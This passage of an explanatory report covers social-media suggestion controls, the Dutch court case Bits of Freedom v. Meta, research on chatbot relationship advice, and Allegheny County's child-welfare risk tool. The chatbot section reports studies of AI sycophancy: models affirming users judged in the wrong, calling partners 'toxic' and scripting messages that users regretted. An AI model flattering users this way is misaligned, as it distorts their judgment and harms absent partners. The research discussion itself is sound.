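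Facebook's spokesperson rejected a general opt-out, saying people wouldn't find it useful because most people like to know when someone they know has joined. That benefits the people who see suggestions, but Leila and Darling wanted to stop appearing in them. As a workaround, the spokesperson suggested setting "Who can send you friend requests?" to "No one". Readers told Hill that they didn't have this option, as Gizmodo Australia reports, and the company then admitted that the workaround failed even for those who did. For a day, people who relied on Facebook's advice might have wrongly believed they were hidden. The company later said that it "fell short" and would do better.

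These few cases from 2016 and 2017 can't show how often such exposure happens or whether it happens as easily now. They do show why dismissing a suggestion is different from being removed from one, since a user who clicks the "X" beside Leila's name has already read it.

### Settings for people who don't want to be suggested

Facebook now has something close to the control it refused in 2017. According to Meta, a user who accepts friend requests only from "Friends of friends" also limits her visibility in People You May Know to friends of friends. This should hide Leila from a client who shares no friends with her. It would help less in Lisa's case, because she practised in a relatively small town, where a doctor and her patients may well have friends in common. Each patient would also have to change the setting personally. Because the same setting controls both friend requests and suggestions,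 nobody can use it to stay out of strangers' suggestions while still accepting friend requests from them.

A person can also try to remove the data. In 2022 Meta released a tool that deletes a phone number or email address that other people have uploaded, and prevents them from uploading it again. It covers Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, according to Gizmodo. The tool lets the subject correct the inputs, which fits Hill's theory of the psychiatrist's case better than any privacy setting does. But The Hacker News (2022) reports that Meta put it inside a help page about "Friending" and described it as a way for "Non-users" to exercise their rights. Someone would have to suspect that a friend's address book is the problem before looking for the tool.

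On Instagram, users can uncheck "Show account suggestions on profiles". According to Meta's *Turn off account suggestions for your Instagram profile*, this removes the list of similar accounts from the user's own profile and keeps the user out of such lists on other people's profiles. The page mentions no other places. Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* explains that Instagram also suggests accounts under "Discover People" and in its Explore tab, so the checkbox may not be a complete opt-out. Users can also disconnect their contacts from Instagram, which stops suggestions based on their own contact list but doesn't remove them from anyone else's.

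Making an account private doesn't necessarily stop an app from suggesting it to others either. Instagram evidently suggests private accounts, since one of the signals it uses to rank suggestions is whether the suggested account is private. This matters for children because the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default, to reduce unwanted contact from strangers. A private account hides a child's posts from strangers, but an app could still suggest the account to them.

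Snapchat has a simpler control, "See Me in Find Friends", which users can turn off to stop being suggested to others, according to iGeeksBlog's *Snapchat privacy settings I changed to make my account more secure*. TikTok users can stop the app from suggesting their accounts to their contacts and Facebook friends, as The Markup's *Stop TikTok from suggesting your account to others* (2024) explains. If these switches work as described, Facebook's old argument that nobody would find an opt-out useful looks weak, since its competitors chose to build one.

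LinkedIn's controls deal mostly with contact details. By default, members can find someone by searching for her email address or phone number, and Adweek's *LinkedIn* explains how to turn that off in the privacy settings. Consumer Reports describes how to stop LinkedIn from scanning a phone's contacts and how to delete those it has already collected. Both steps give LinkedIn fewer ways to connect two people, but neither lets a member opt out of being suggested to others.

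### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives rights over recommender systems mainly to the people who see the recommendations. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of these systems, including which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change them. If a platform has several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible from the section where the ranking takes place.

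Article 38 goes further for very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A chronological feed of posts from accounts that the user follows qualifies, but a list of the most popular posts in the country might too. Press reports often confuse a feed without profiling with a feed without an algorithm, as Dutch News does in *Court tells Meta to give Dutch users algorithm-free feed option* (2025). Sorting posts by date is also an algorithm, though a very simple one.

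Meta also describes ways to find people without personalised suggestions. Facebook users can search in the Feeds tab, and Instagram users can click "Discover more accounts". These options change what a user sees but don't stop her from being suggested to other people. Article 27 wouldn't have helped Leila much either, because it gives her only a general account of how the system works, and she needed to know why it had connected her with those particular men.

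### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Even for the people who see the recommendations, a right to an unprofiled feed can be of little use if the platform makes it tiresome to exercise. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over this in September 2025. Facebook and Instagram both had an unprofiled option, but Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* reports that Instagram hid it behind the app's logo and Facebook put it in a different menu. Meta also returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between some of its sections. Bits of Freedom complained as well that the unprofiled feed had a different interface that lacked essential functions.

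The District Court of Amsterdam heard the case in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters, because the Netherlands was to hold national elections on 29 October. On 2 October it ruled for Bits of Freedom. As Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court reasoned that choosing an unprofiled feed takes a deliberate act, and that a user who moves from one section of the app to another hasn't deliberately reversed that choice. Making users choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court found that this breached Articles 27(3) and 38, as well as Article 25, which prohibits dark patterns (designs that manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely).

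The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed when they change sections or close and reopen the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on the pages that had failed the test: Instagram's home page on Android, Facebook's home page, and the short-video section, Reels, on both services. The court cited Meta's comment sections as a model, where users can directly select "For you" or "Latest". The order didn't make the unprofiled feed the default, so people who did nothing would still get the profiled one.

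It matters whether the choice of an unprofiled feed persists. Suppose someone opens Instagram ten times a day and wants the unprofiled feed every time. If the choice lasts, she makes it once, but if it resets each time she opens the app, she has to make it about 300 times a month. Even if she remembers nine times out of ten, she will avoid the profiled feed all day on only about 35 percent of days (0.9^10). The figure would be lower if she also had to choose again inside the app.

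With a reset, she has to refuse the profiled feed each time it appears, as with Tinder's Daily Drop icon, so she hasn't really opted out. The reset also favours the profiled feed, because Meta applied it to users who had chosen the unprofiled one, while those who left the profiled feed on never had to confirm anything.

Meta argued that any measures should apply only until the elections, because the urgency would then be over. It also said that the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months, so it couldn't meet the court's two-week deadline. Fabbri takes these two arguments together as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That may be too strong, since parties to a lawsuit often make inconsistent alternative arguments. But if the court had accepted both, Meta would never have had to change anything, because the order would have lapsed months before the work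 was finished.

EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November the Amsterdam Court of Appeal extended Meta's deadline to 31 December. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, which was roughly half the minimum time it had claimed to need. Around 4 percent of users remained on the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems. Although Bits of Freedom had won its case in about a month, the changes came long after the elections that had made the case urgent.

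Meta also appealed, but a day before the hearing it withdrew all but its procedural objections, chiefly its claim that the case hadn't been urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to 10 million euros. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reassess the facts. That court hadn't ruled by late July, when Fabbri wrote that a win could allow Meta to restore the old feed.

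Meta objected more broadly that such questions belong to the European Commission and other European regulators, not national courts. The DSA allows private lawsuits, and Jahangir (2025), in *What a Dutch court ruling against Meta signals for private DSA enforcement*, describes this as one of the first to succeed. Still, Meta has a point about the practical result, because Dutch users now have a lasting choice, users elsewhere in the EU don't have the same guarantee, and courts in other countries could demand different designs. The Commission could have prevented this by specifying what a compliant control looks like, but Fabbri found no official interpretation of Article 27(3).

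### How many people want an unprofiled feed

Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control that Bits of Freedom won for them. The Commission didn't have the answer in August 2025, when it invited bids for research into how often people adjust their recommendations, including by switching to an unprofiled feed. A low figure from before the Dutch ruling would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few people want the option, or that few could find it and fewer still kept selecting it. Meta has the data to separate these explanations by comparing the Netherlands with neighbouring countries. If the share of users on the unprofiled feed has risen well above the neighbouring countries' share since January 2026, the old design was suppressing demand.

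There is better evidence on the effects of a chronological feed. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved a random group of consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or political knowledge.

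These results give little reason to think that a chronological feed makes people better informed. They suggest why a platform that earns money from attention might prefer users to return to the profiled feed. But the researchers chose the feed for their participants, and someone who selects it herself may follow different accounts or want different things from the app. The court held that a user who has chosen the unprofiled feed should keep it until she changes her mind, and its argument didn't depend on that feed being better.

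## Chatbots that advise on relationships and suggest what to write

Dating apps and social networks recommend people unprompted, whereas chatbots give advice when users ask for it. A user might describe a quarrel with her partner and ask who was right, whether to apologise, or what to text him. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

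A woman who asks a chatbot for advice about her partner is free to ignore the answer. No procedure requires her to consider it, so there is nothing to override. Nobody counts how often she disagrees, so nobody will notice if she follows the advice too readily. Her partner has less protection than a stranger on a dating app, who can at least turn down a match. He usually doesn't know the conversation took place. He can't correct her account or object to the advice, and he finds out about it only through how she treats him.

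### One quarrel, told from one side

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that her boyfriend, Tom, cancelled their weekend away the night before, saying only that he "couldn't face it". She asks whether he is being selfish and wants help writing a message telling him she is done making plans with him. She leaves out three things she knows. The table adds them one at a time and shows how sensible advice would change.

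| What Nadia has told the chatbot | Sensible advice |
|---|---|
| Tom cancelled the night before | He let her down, and she can tell him so |
| She had also invited two friends along without asking him | She may owe him an apology too, and should ask what he couldn't face |
| He offered to pay for the hotel and suggested another weekend | He still wants to go away with her, so the message is out of proportion |
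| Earlier that week he had mentioned that his father was having hospital tests | Drop the message, ring him and ask about his father |

Nadia needn't have been dishonest, since angry people tend to tell the parts of a story that explain their anger. A chatbot could bring out the rest by asking what else happened that week, or how Tom would describe it. But it can't get from Nadia what she doesn't know. If Tom's father had asked him to keep a bad result secret, only Tom could say so.

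Even an adviser with no tendency to flatter would make mistakes if it heard only the user's account. In a made-up example, the user is mainly at fault in 100 of 200 quarrels. Of the 100 users who aren't at fault, 90 sound blameless in their own accounts, and so do 60 of the 100 who are. An adviser that tells all 150 blameless-sounding users they were right will mislead 60 of them, or 40 percent. A model that flatters less would therefore still need better information.

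### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote. For example, if a user writes that she did something wrong, the chatbot might reply that she did what was right for her.

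The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Another language model classified the replies. The main measure was the share of replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action, out of those that clearly did or didn't.

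The models affirmed the author of the Reddit post in 51 percent of cases on average. This test is the most revealing of the three because the Reddit users and the models read the same one-sided accounts. Those accounts included the facts that counted against the author, so missing information can't explain the difference in their judgments. Telling a chatbot about the hospital tests will help Nadia only if the model gives them proper weight.

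The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users' actions 49 percent more often than people do, is easy to misread. On the general requests, human advisers affirmed the action 39 percent of the time. The chart shows the models averaging 48 above that, apparently in percentage points, which would put them at about 87 percent. But the typical model's answer was clear enough to be counted for only about 885 of the 3,027 requests. The researchers report that their findings hold when they also count implicit affirmation.

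*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes an exchange of letters about the study in *Science*. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond in real social situations, where they also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict, that paid online workers gave similar judgments, and that a comparison with close friends remained an open question. Meng's point limits the claim that AI is more flattering than people. Nadia's best friend might have taken her side too, but Nadia would know that her friend was biased, whereas participants in the study often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

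The 11 models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which newer models have replaced. Some later evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Its 2026 post *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic's automatic classifier produced these figures, and they aren't comparable with the Stanford ones, but they suggest that sycophancy remains a particular problem in conversations about relationships.

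### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, on the side the community had judged wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to disapprove. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

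| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the affirming reply on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar difference. About 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

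The second experiment is new in the journal version. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, had 1,604 participants and didn't test whether the apparent source of the advice matters. In the new experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. A label reminding Nadia that she is talking to a machine would therefore probably not protect her. A neutral tone probably wouldn't either, since warm and neutral replies had the same effect.

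The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of hearing "you were right" with that of hearing "you were wrong", and they can't show whether Nadia would be worse off than if she had asked nobody. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgment, but participants had less at stake in them.

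The title's claim about dependence has weaker support. Participants rated the affirming replies as higher in quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return for similar questions, but nobody tracked whether they did.

### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, randomly assigned 2,302 British participants to nine groups. Participants in eight groups talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their choice of health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether those instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. The ninth group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone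 whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

In the eight advice groups, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. Among people who talked about relationships, the figure was 70.5 percent. But 59.5 percent of the hobby group also said they had, so part of the high figure may reflect a general willingness to try things, or to tell researchers they did. The personal topics added about 16 percentage points. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, a small effect but relevant to chatbots that keep information about their users.

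Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time, about as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge AI's limits. That would be a fair criticism if the advice was bad, but the trial gives little reason to think so. A filter checked each reply, and the researchers estimate that only 0.09 percent of the model's messages would have been potentially harmful without it. A person who follows good advice to have a difficult talk with her husband is still in control, and she may have already planned the talk and wanted encouragement.

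The researchers also found no sign of algorithm aversion. In the earlier forecasting experiments, aversion appeared after people watched a model make measurable mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage rarely gets such clear feedback. If she takes its advice and the marriage ends, she can't find out what would have happened otherwise.

People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of the hobby group, so motivated people may do better whatever the advice. The trial tested a single conversation with ordinary members of the public, so it can't show what effect months of advice would have.

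*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice from AI if it came with a bad justification. This suggests that it's useful to ask a chatbot for its reasons. If it calls Tom selfish, Nadia can check whether its reasons fit what she knows about him, which is a better test of the claim than reading the verdict alone.

### Verdicts and scripts in real conversations

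Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude models to rate and summarise the transcripts. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, and for conversations in which users let the AI make their moral judgments or take over decisions and actions that depend on their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely tell from a transcript whether the user had acted against their own values.

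About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1 percent for software development. In one group of conversations, the chatbot called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. The users accepted these descriptions and decided to end relationships based on them. In another group, the chatbot wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

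On the researchers' scale, a user who keeps asking "what should I do" can reach the moderate level even if every answer is sensible, so the 8 percent figure doesn't mean that the chatbot misled one user in twelve. A conversation gets the lowest rating for moral judgments only if the AI offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. The scale is therefore based on the assumption that verdicts carry a risk, and its results aren't independent evidence of that risk.

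Stronger evidence comes from users' regret. The researchers found about 50 cases in which users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and many quickly regretted it. The summary includes the phrase "It wasn't me." In total, 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, contained signs that a user had acted against her values. The true number is probably higher, since a user whose message ends a friendship has little reason to tell the chatbot. But the study did not compare these messages with those that people write in anger without help, many of which they also regret.

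Users seemed to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that a user had acted against her values. A rating given at the end of a pleasant chat is therefore a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

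Cheng and colleagues argue that training on such ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea on Anthropic's preference model, software that scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave it up to 32 replies to each of a set of prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the reply it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model was less harmful than raw user ratings would suggest, at least on these artificial prompts, but it didn't correct the problem.

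### What developers say a model should do

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer to one version of Nadia's question, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. The company summarised its approach to personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding", and said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon. It also acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it had withdrawn the update.

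The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, is more general. OpenAI's summary says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The February 2025 edition, quoted by wphillipmoore (2026), adds that an assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request runs counter to the user's interests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes in the 18 August 2026 edition, including clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. "Tom is selfish, so what should I text him?" contains such a premise. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults that users can change, so Nadia may be able to get a blunter answer by asking for one.

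Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and avoid both sycophancy and forms of reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a failure of honesty. This leaves more room for a verdict than OpenAI's 2025 statement does. For example, if Nadia asks whether inviting the friends was inconsiderate, Claude may have to say yes to be honest.

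Models don't always behave as their developers promise in written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's overly agreeable update as an example. The sycophancy that Anthropic later measured in relationship conversations is another.

### Should a chatbot say who was right?

People who want chatbots to hold back can argue that a chatbot has only Nadia's account and no way to get Tom's. It also has no information about what she wants from a relationship. A cancelled weekend may be trivial to her, or she may value reliability above almost everything. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering her, however good its intentions. Scale makes this worse, because a chatbot that gives odd advice about loyalty could affect millions of relationships, whereas a friend who gives the same advice can damage only a few.

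Miami Herald (2026) quotes a commentator on the Stanford study who argues that relationships deepen through social friction, and that unconditional agreement keeps people from learning from it. A chatbot that encourages Nadia to go back to Tom with a question preserves some of that friction.

However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret neutral replies as approval. If Nadia asks whether to send an unkind message and the chatbot declines to give a verdict and only helps her list pros and cons, she may reasonably take that as approval. Their experiments also suggest that criticism can be useful, since people who received it were more willing to make amends. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that AI advice by default doesn't tell people they are wrong, and that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations.

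Chatbots have the strongest reason to speak plainly when someone may be in danger. A woman who describes a partner choking her shouldn't get a balanced list of reasons to stay. Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis, safety should come before concerns about empowerment. But a strict rule against telling users to leave could easily make a model too cautious here, and a model that readily labels partners as abusive could do harm in many other conversations.

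Much of the disagreement disappears if a chatbot judges people's actions but not their characters. "If you invited your friends without asking him, you owe him an apology" includes the fact it depends on, so Nadia can reject the verdict if that fact is wrong. "Tom is a narcissist" is a claim about someone the chatbot has never met. Whether Nadia should leave him depends on her values as well as the facts. So a reasonable policy would be to give conditional verdicts on specific acts, with reasons, and leave the decision about the relationship to the user. None of the experiments above tested that policy, and it wouldn't help if the user left out the fact that matters.

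### Suggested wording

Many apps also suggest what to write. Gmail, for example, shows short replies that a user can send with one tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a policy question by text, with or without such "smart replies". People who had them communicated faster and used more positive language, and their partners felt closer to them and found them more cooperative. But people judged a partner less favourably the more they suspected that partner of using smart replies.

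The recipient may benefit from the suggestions as long as he doesn't notice them, which is an uncomfortable basis for a close relationship. Tom might be glad to receive a warm apology, but he would probably want to know whether Nadia chose the words, because an apology is partly evidence of what she thinks. A suggested "Sounds good!" to confirm lunch doesn't raise this problem. The cases of regret in the Claude study suggest that senders also care whether the words are their own.

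In 2025, the dating app Hinge introduced a tool that comments on users' answers to profile questions, for example by encouraging them to say more, but leaves the writing to them. This preserves the user's own voice better than text written by the software would, but it still pushes many profiles towards the kind of answer the software is designed to encourage.

It is less clear whether suggestions influence people who don't accept them. In a second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues varied whether the smart replies were positive or negative, and the emotional tone of the conversations changed accordingly. They attributed the change to people sending the suggestions, not merely seeing them, which suggests that a smart reply has little effect on a user who ignores it.

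Later experiments suggest that writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer were more likely to argue for that answer, and to express it in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other political and social questions in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't remove the effect.

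These experiments randomly assigned people to see suggestions, but participants chose which to accept. They therefore show the average effect of having suggestions on the screen, and can't cleanly compare people who accepted them with people who typed every word. Opinions about social media may also be easier to shift than feelings about a boyfriend. Still, if Nadia wants to find out what she thinks, it would be sensible to write a first draft before looking at anyone else's.

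### What the user can control

A user who wants advice without giving up the decision has several options:

- She can turn statements into questions. Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) passes on this tip from the UK AI Security Institute, on the grounds that emphatic statements encourage sycophancy. "Was Tom selfish to cancel?" is better than "Tom was so selfish to cancel".
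- She can describe the quarrel in the third person without revealing which side she is on. A chatbot that can't tell whom to flatter has less opportunity to do it, though she may still give herself away in how she tells the story.
- She can ask for the best case for her partner, and for the facts that would change the advice.
- She can ask for reasons and disregard a verdict that comes without them.
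- She can use a draft for ideas and then write the message herself, or wait a day before sending it.
- She can turn suggested replies off, which Gmail allows in its settings.
- She can show her partner the conversation, or at least tell him what she asked.

Only the last of these gives the partner a say. But it could start a second quarrel, and it would be dangerous advice for someone who is afraid of her partner.

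A chatbot's memory is another input that the user can correct. Suppose Nadia told ChatGPT about an earlier argument with Tom, and it stored that he is unreliable. When she mentions the cancelled weekend months later, the software may treat it as part of a pattern, even if she and Tom settled that argument the same evening. People rarely go back to a chatbot to report that everything is fine, so its record of a relationship is likely to contain more quarrels than reconciliations.

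ChatGPT users can read their saved memories in the settings and delete them one at a time, or turn memory off. Since April 2025 the chatbot has also been able to use past conversations, so deleting a saved memory may not be enough. OpenAI advises people who want to remove something completely to delete both the memory and the chat in which they mentioned it. A temporary chat doesn't use existing memories or create new ones, so it is the simplest choice if Nadia wants to discuss a quarrel without adding it to ChatGPT's memory. Claude keeps a summary of what it has learned about a user, and the user can edit it.

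Editing the chatbot's note about Tom can be better than deleting it. Deleting it only removes a misleading fact, while Nadia could make the note more accurate by adding that his father was ill at the time. Her edits can also make the record worse, because nobody checks them against Tom's version. He can't open her settings, and he can't ask her to change a note he doesn't know exists.

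## Child protection hotlines: screeners who override a risk score

A child protection worker who disregards a risk score may have to justify that decision to a supervisor. The best-studied tool that produces such scores is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help decide which reports about families to investigate. The county has let outside researchers analyse its records and watch its staff at work, which agencies seldom allow.

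### From phone call to decision

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how the county's screeners used the first version of the tool. (The lead author is a different Cheng from the one who studied chatbots.)

1. A teacher, relative or neighbour phones the hotline. A caseworker writes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records.
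2. She assesses the children's immediate safety and longer-term risk. Then she recommends "screening in" the family, which means sending an investigator, or "screening out", which means not sending one.
3. She runs the tool, which gives each child two scores from 1 to 20. One ranks the predicted chance that the child will enter foster care within two years if the agency investigates. The other ranks the chance that someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. The screen shows only the highest score of any child in the family.
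4. A supervisor reads the report and the score, and decides.
5. If any child's foster care score is 18 or more, the screen labels the family a "mandatory screen-in". The supervisor can still screen the family out, but has to document the reasons.

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, so the score matters mainly for neglect and other less specific concerns. The tool calculates the score from county records on demographics, earlier child welfare reports, criminal history, public mental health care and, in the first version, welfare benefits. It doesn't use the allegation itself, and one caseworker complained that the score would be the same if the caller had reported a killing in front of the children.

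Because the screen shows the highest score, one child can determine the score shown for the whole family, and a family with more children is more likely to get a high one. The "mandatory" label applied to 29 percent of the children whose cases were open to discretion. Cheng and colleagues count 21 percent of the labelled children as screened out anyway. A study of the tool's first 17 months, which counted the labels that staff actually saw, puts the figure at about a third.

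### What staff did when the scores were wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault to test whether people catch a tool's errors, since it would have been unethical to show screeners false scores on purpose. Some database queries had returned zeros instead of facts about a family's past, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

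| What the screen showed | What the correct data gave | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| Mandatory screen-in | All families with this label | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in | A score too low for the label | 57% |

If staff had blindly followed what the screen showed, the rates would have been the same within each pair. But they clearly hadn't ignored it either. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58 percent before the tool arrived to 71 percent afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent.

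The staff were much better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were correct. They overrode the mandatory label more often when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57 percent of the families who had been given it by mistake.

Saying that the caseworkers "caught" the errors may also give them too much credit. The correct records were still in the county's database, and caseworkers looked there before they ran the tool. A caseworker who found three earlier investigations would worry about the family whatever the score, even without noticing that the tool had missed them. Checking the records is still a useful safeguard. Skitka's students also had accurate instruments in front of them, but often followed the computer instead.

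De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped, since these caseworkers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. They ask whether people who start the job with a score on the screen will develop the same habit, which can't be determined from this study. The study also doesn't show that the staff were right about the families, because its "correct" score is only what the model would have produced with the right data. But there is some independent support for their judgment in what investigators found. They opened a case for more than half of the families they investigated with understated scores in the 11 to 15 band, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that band.

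### Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the rule would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who saw the scores screened in 62 percent and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

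| Share of all children in each group | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only rule and workers both screen in | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Rule screens in, workers screen out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Rule screens out, workers screen in | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Both screen out | 15.9% | 29.6% |

(The paper's text gives 29.5 percent for white children in the third row, but its totals imply 19.5.)

Workers departed from the rule about as often for Black children (35 percent) as for white children (37 percent), but in different directions. For Black children, they mostly decided against an investigation that the rule would have ordered, while for white children they added an investigation slightly more often than they decided against one. Disagreement rates alone don't show this difference, which narrowed the gap in investigation rates between the two groups.

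Not all of these disagreements were overrides, because the researchers invented the rule and staff saw no clear recommendation for scores from 10 to 14. The cut-off of 15 also produces one of the largest gaps, but workers' decisions had a smaller gap than the rule at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

Most of the workers denied that they were trying to narrow the racial gap. Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Since Black families in the county have more of that contact on average, correcting for this error would narrow the gap even if the worker never thought about race. In one case the researchers watched, a family scored 20 after heavy use of public mental health services. The caseworker wanted to screen it out because the child was already in custody, so investigating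 the home would achieve nothing. Five caseworkers said they considered race to allow for biased reporting. One of them was reviewing the case of a boy who needed nine root canals, and believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white.

The evidence doesn't establish that the tool itself made screening fairer. The gap was 11.3 points in the year and a half before the county introduced the tool, so workers mostly prevented a larger gap that the score would have created. Other policies also changed around the same time, and the county didn't introduce the tool at random. The gap can narrow even when investigations of Black families increase. Cheng and colleagues found that the rate for Black children rose from 52.5 to 61.8 percent, while the rate for white children rose even more. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using a different sample, found a slight fall for Black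 children.

A smaller gap is an improvement only if the larger one was unjustified. If more children in one group are in danger, equal rates would leave some of them without help, and the screening figures alone don't show how much of the gap reflects need. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the studies in which judges widened racial gaps by departing from a score.

### A target that the workers don't share

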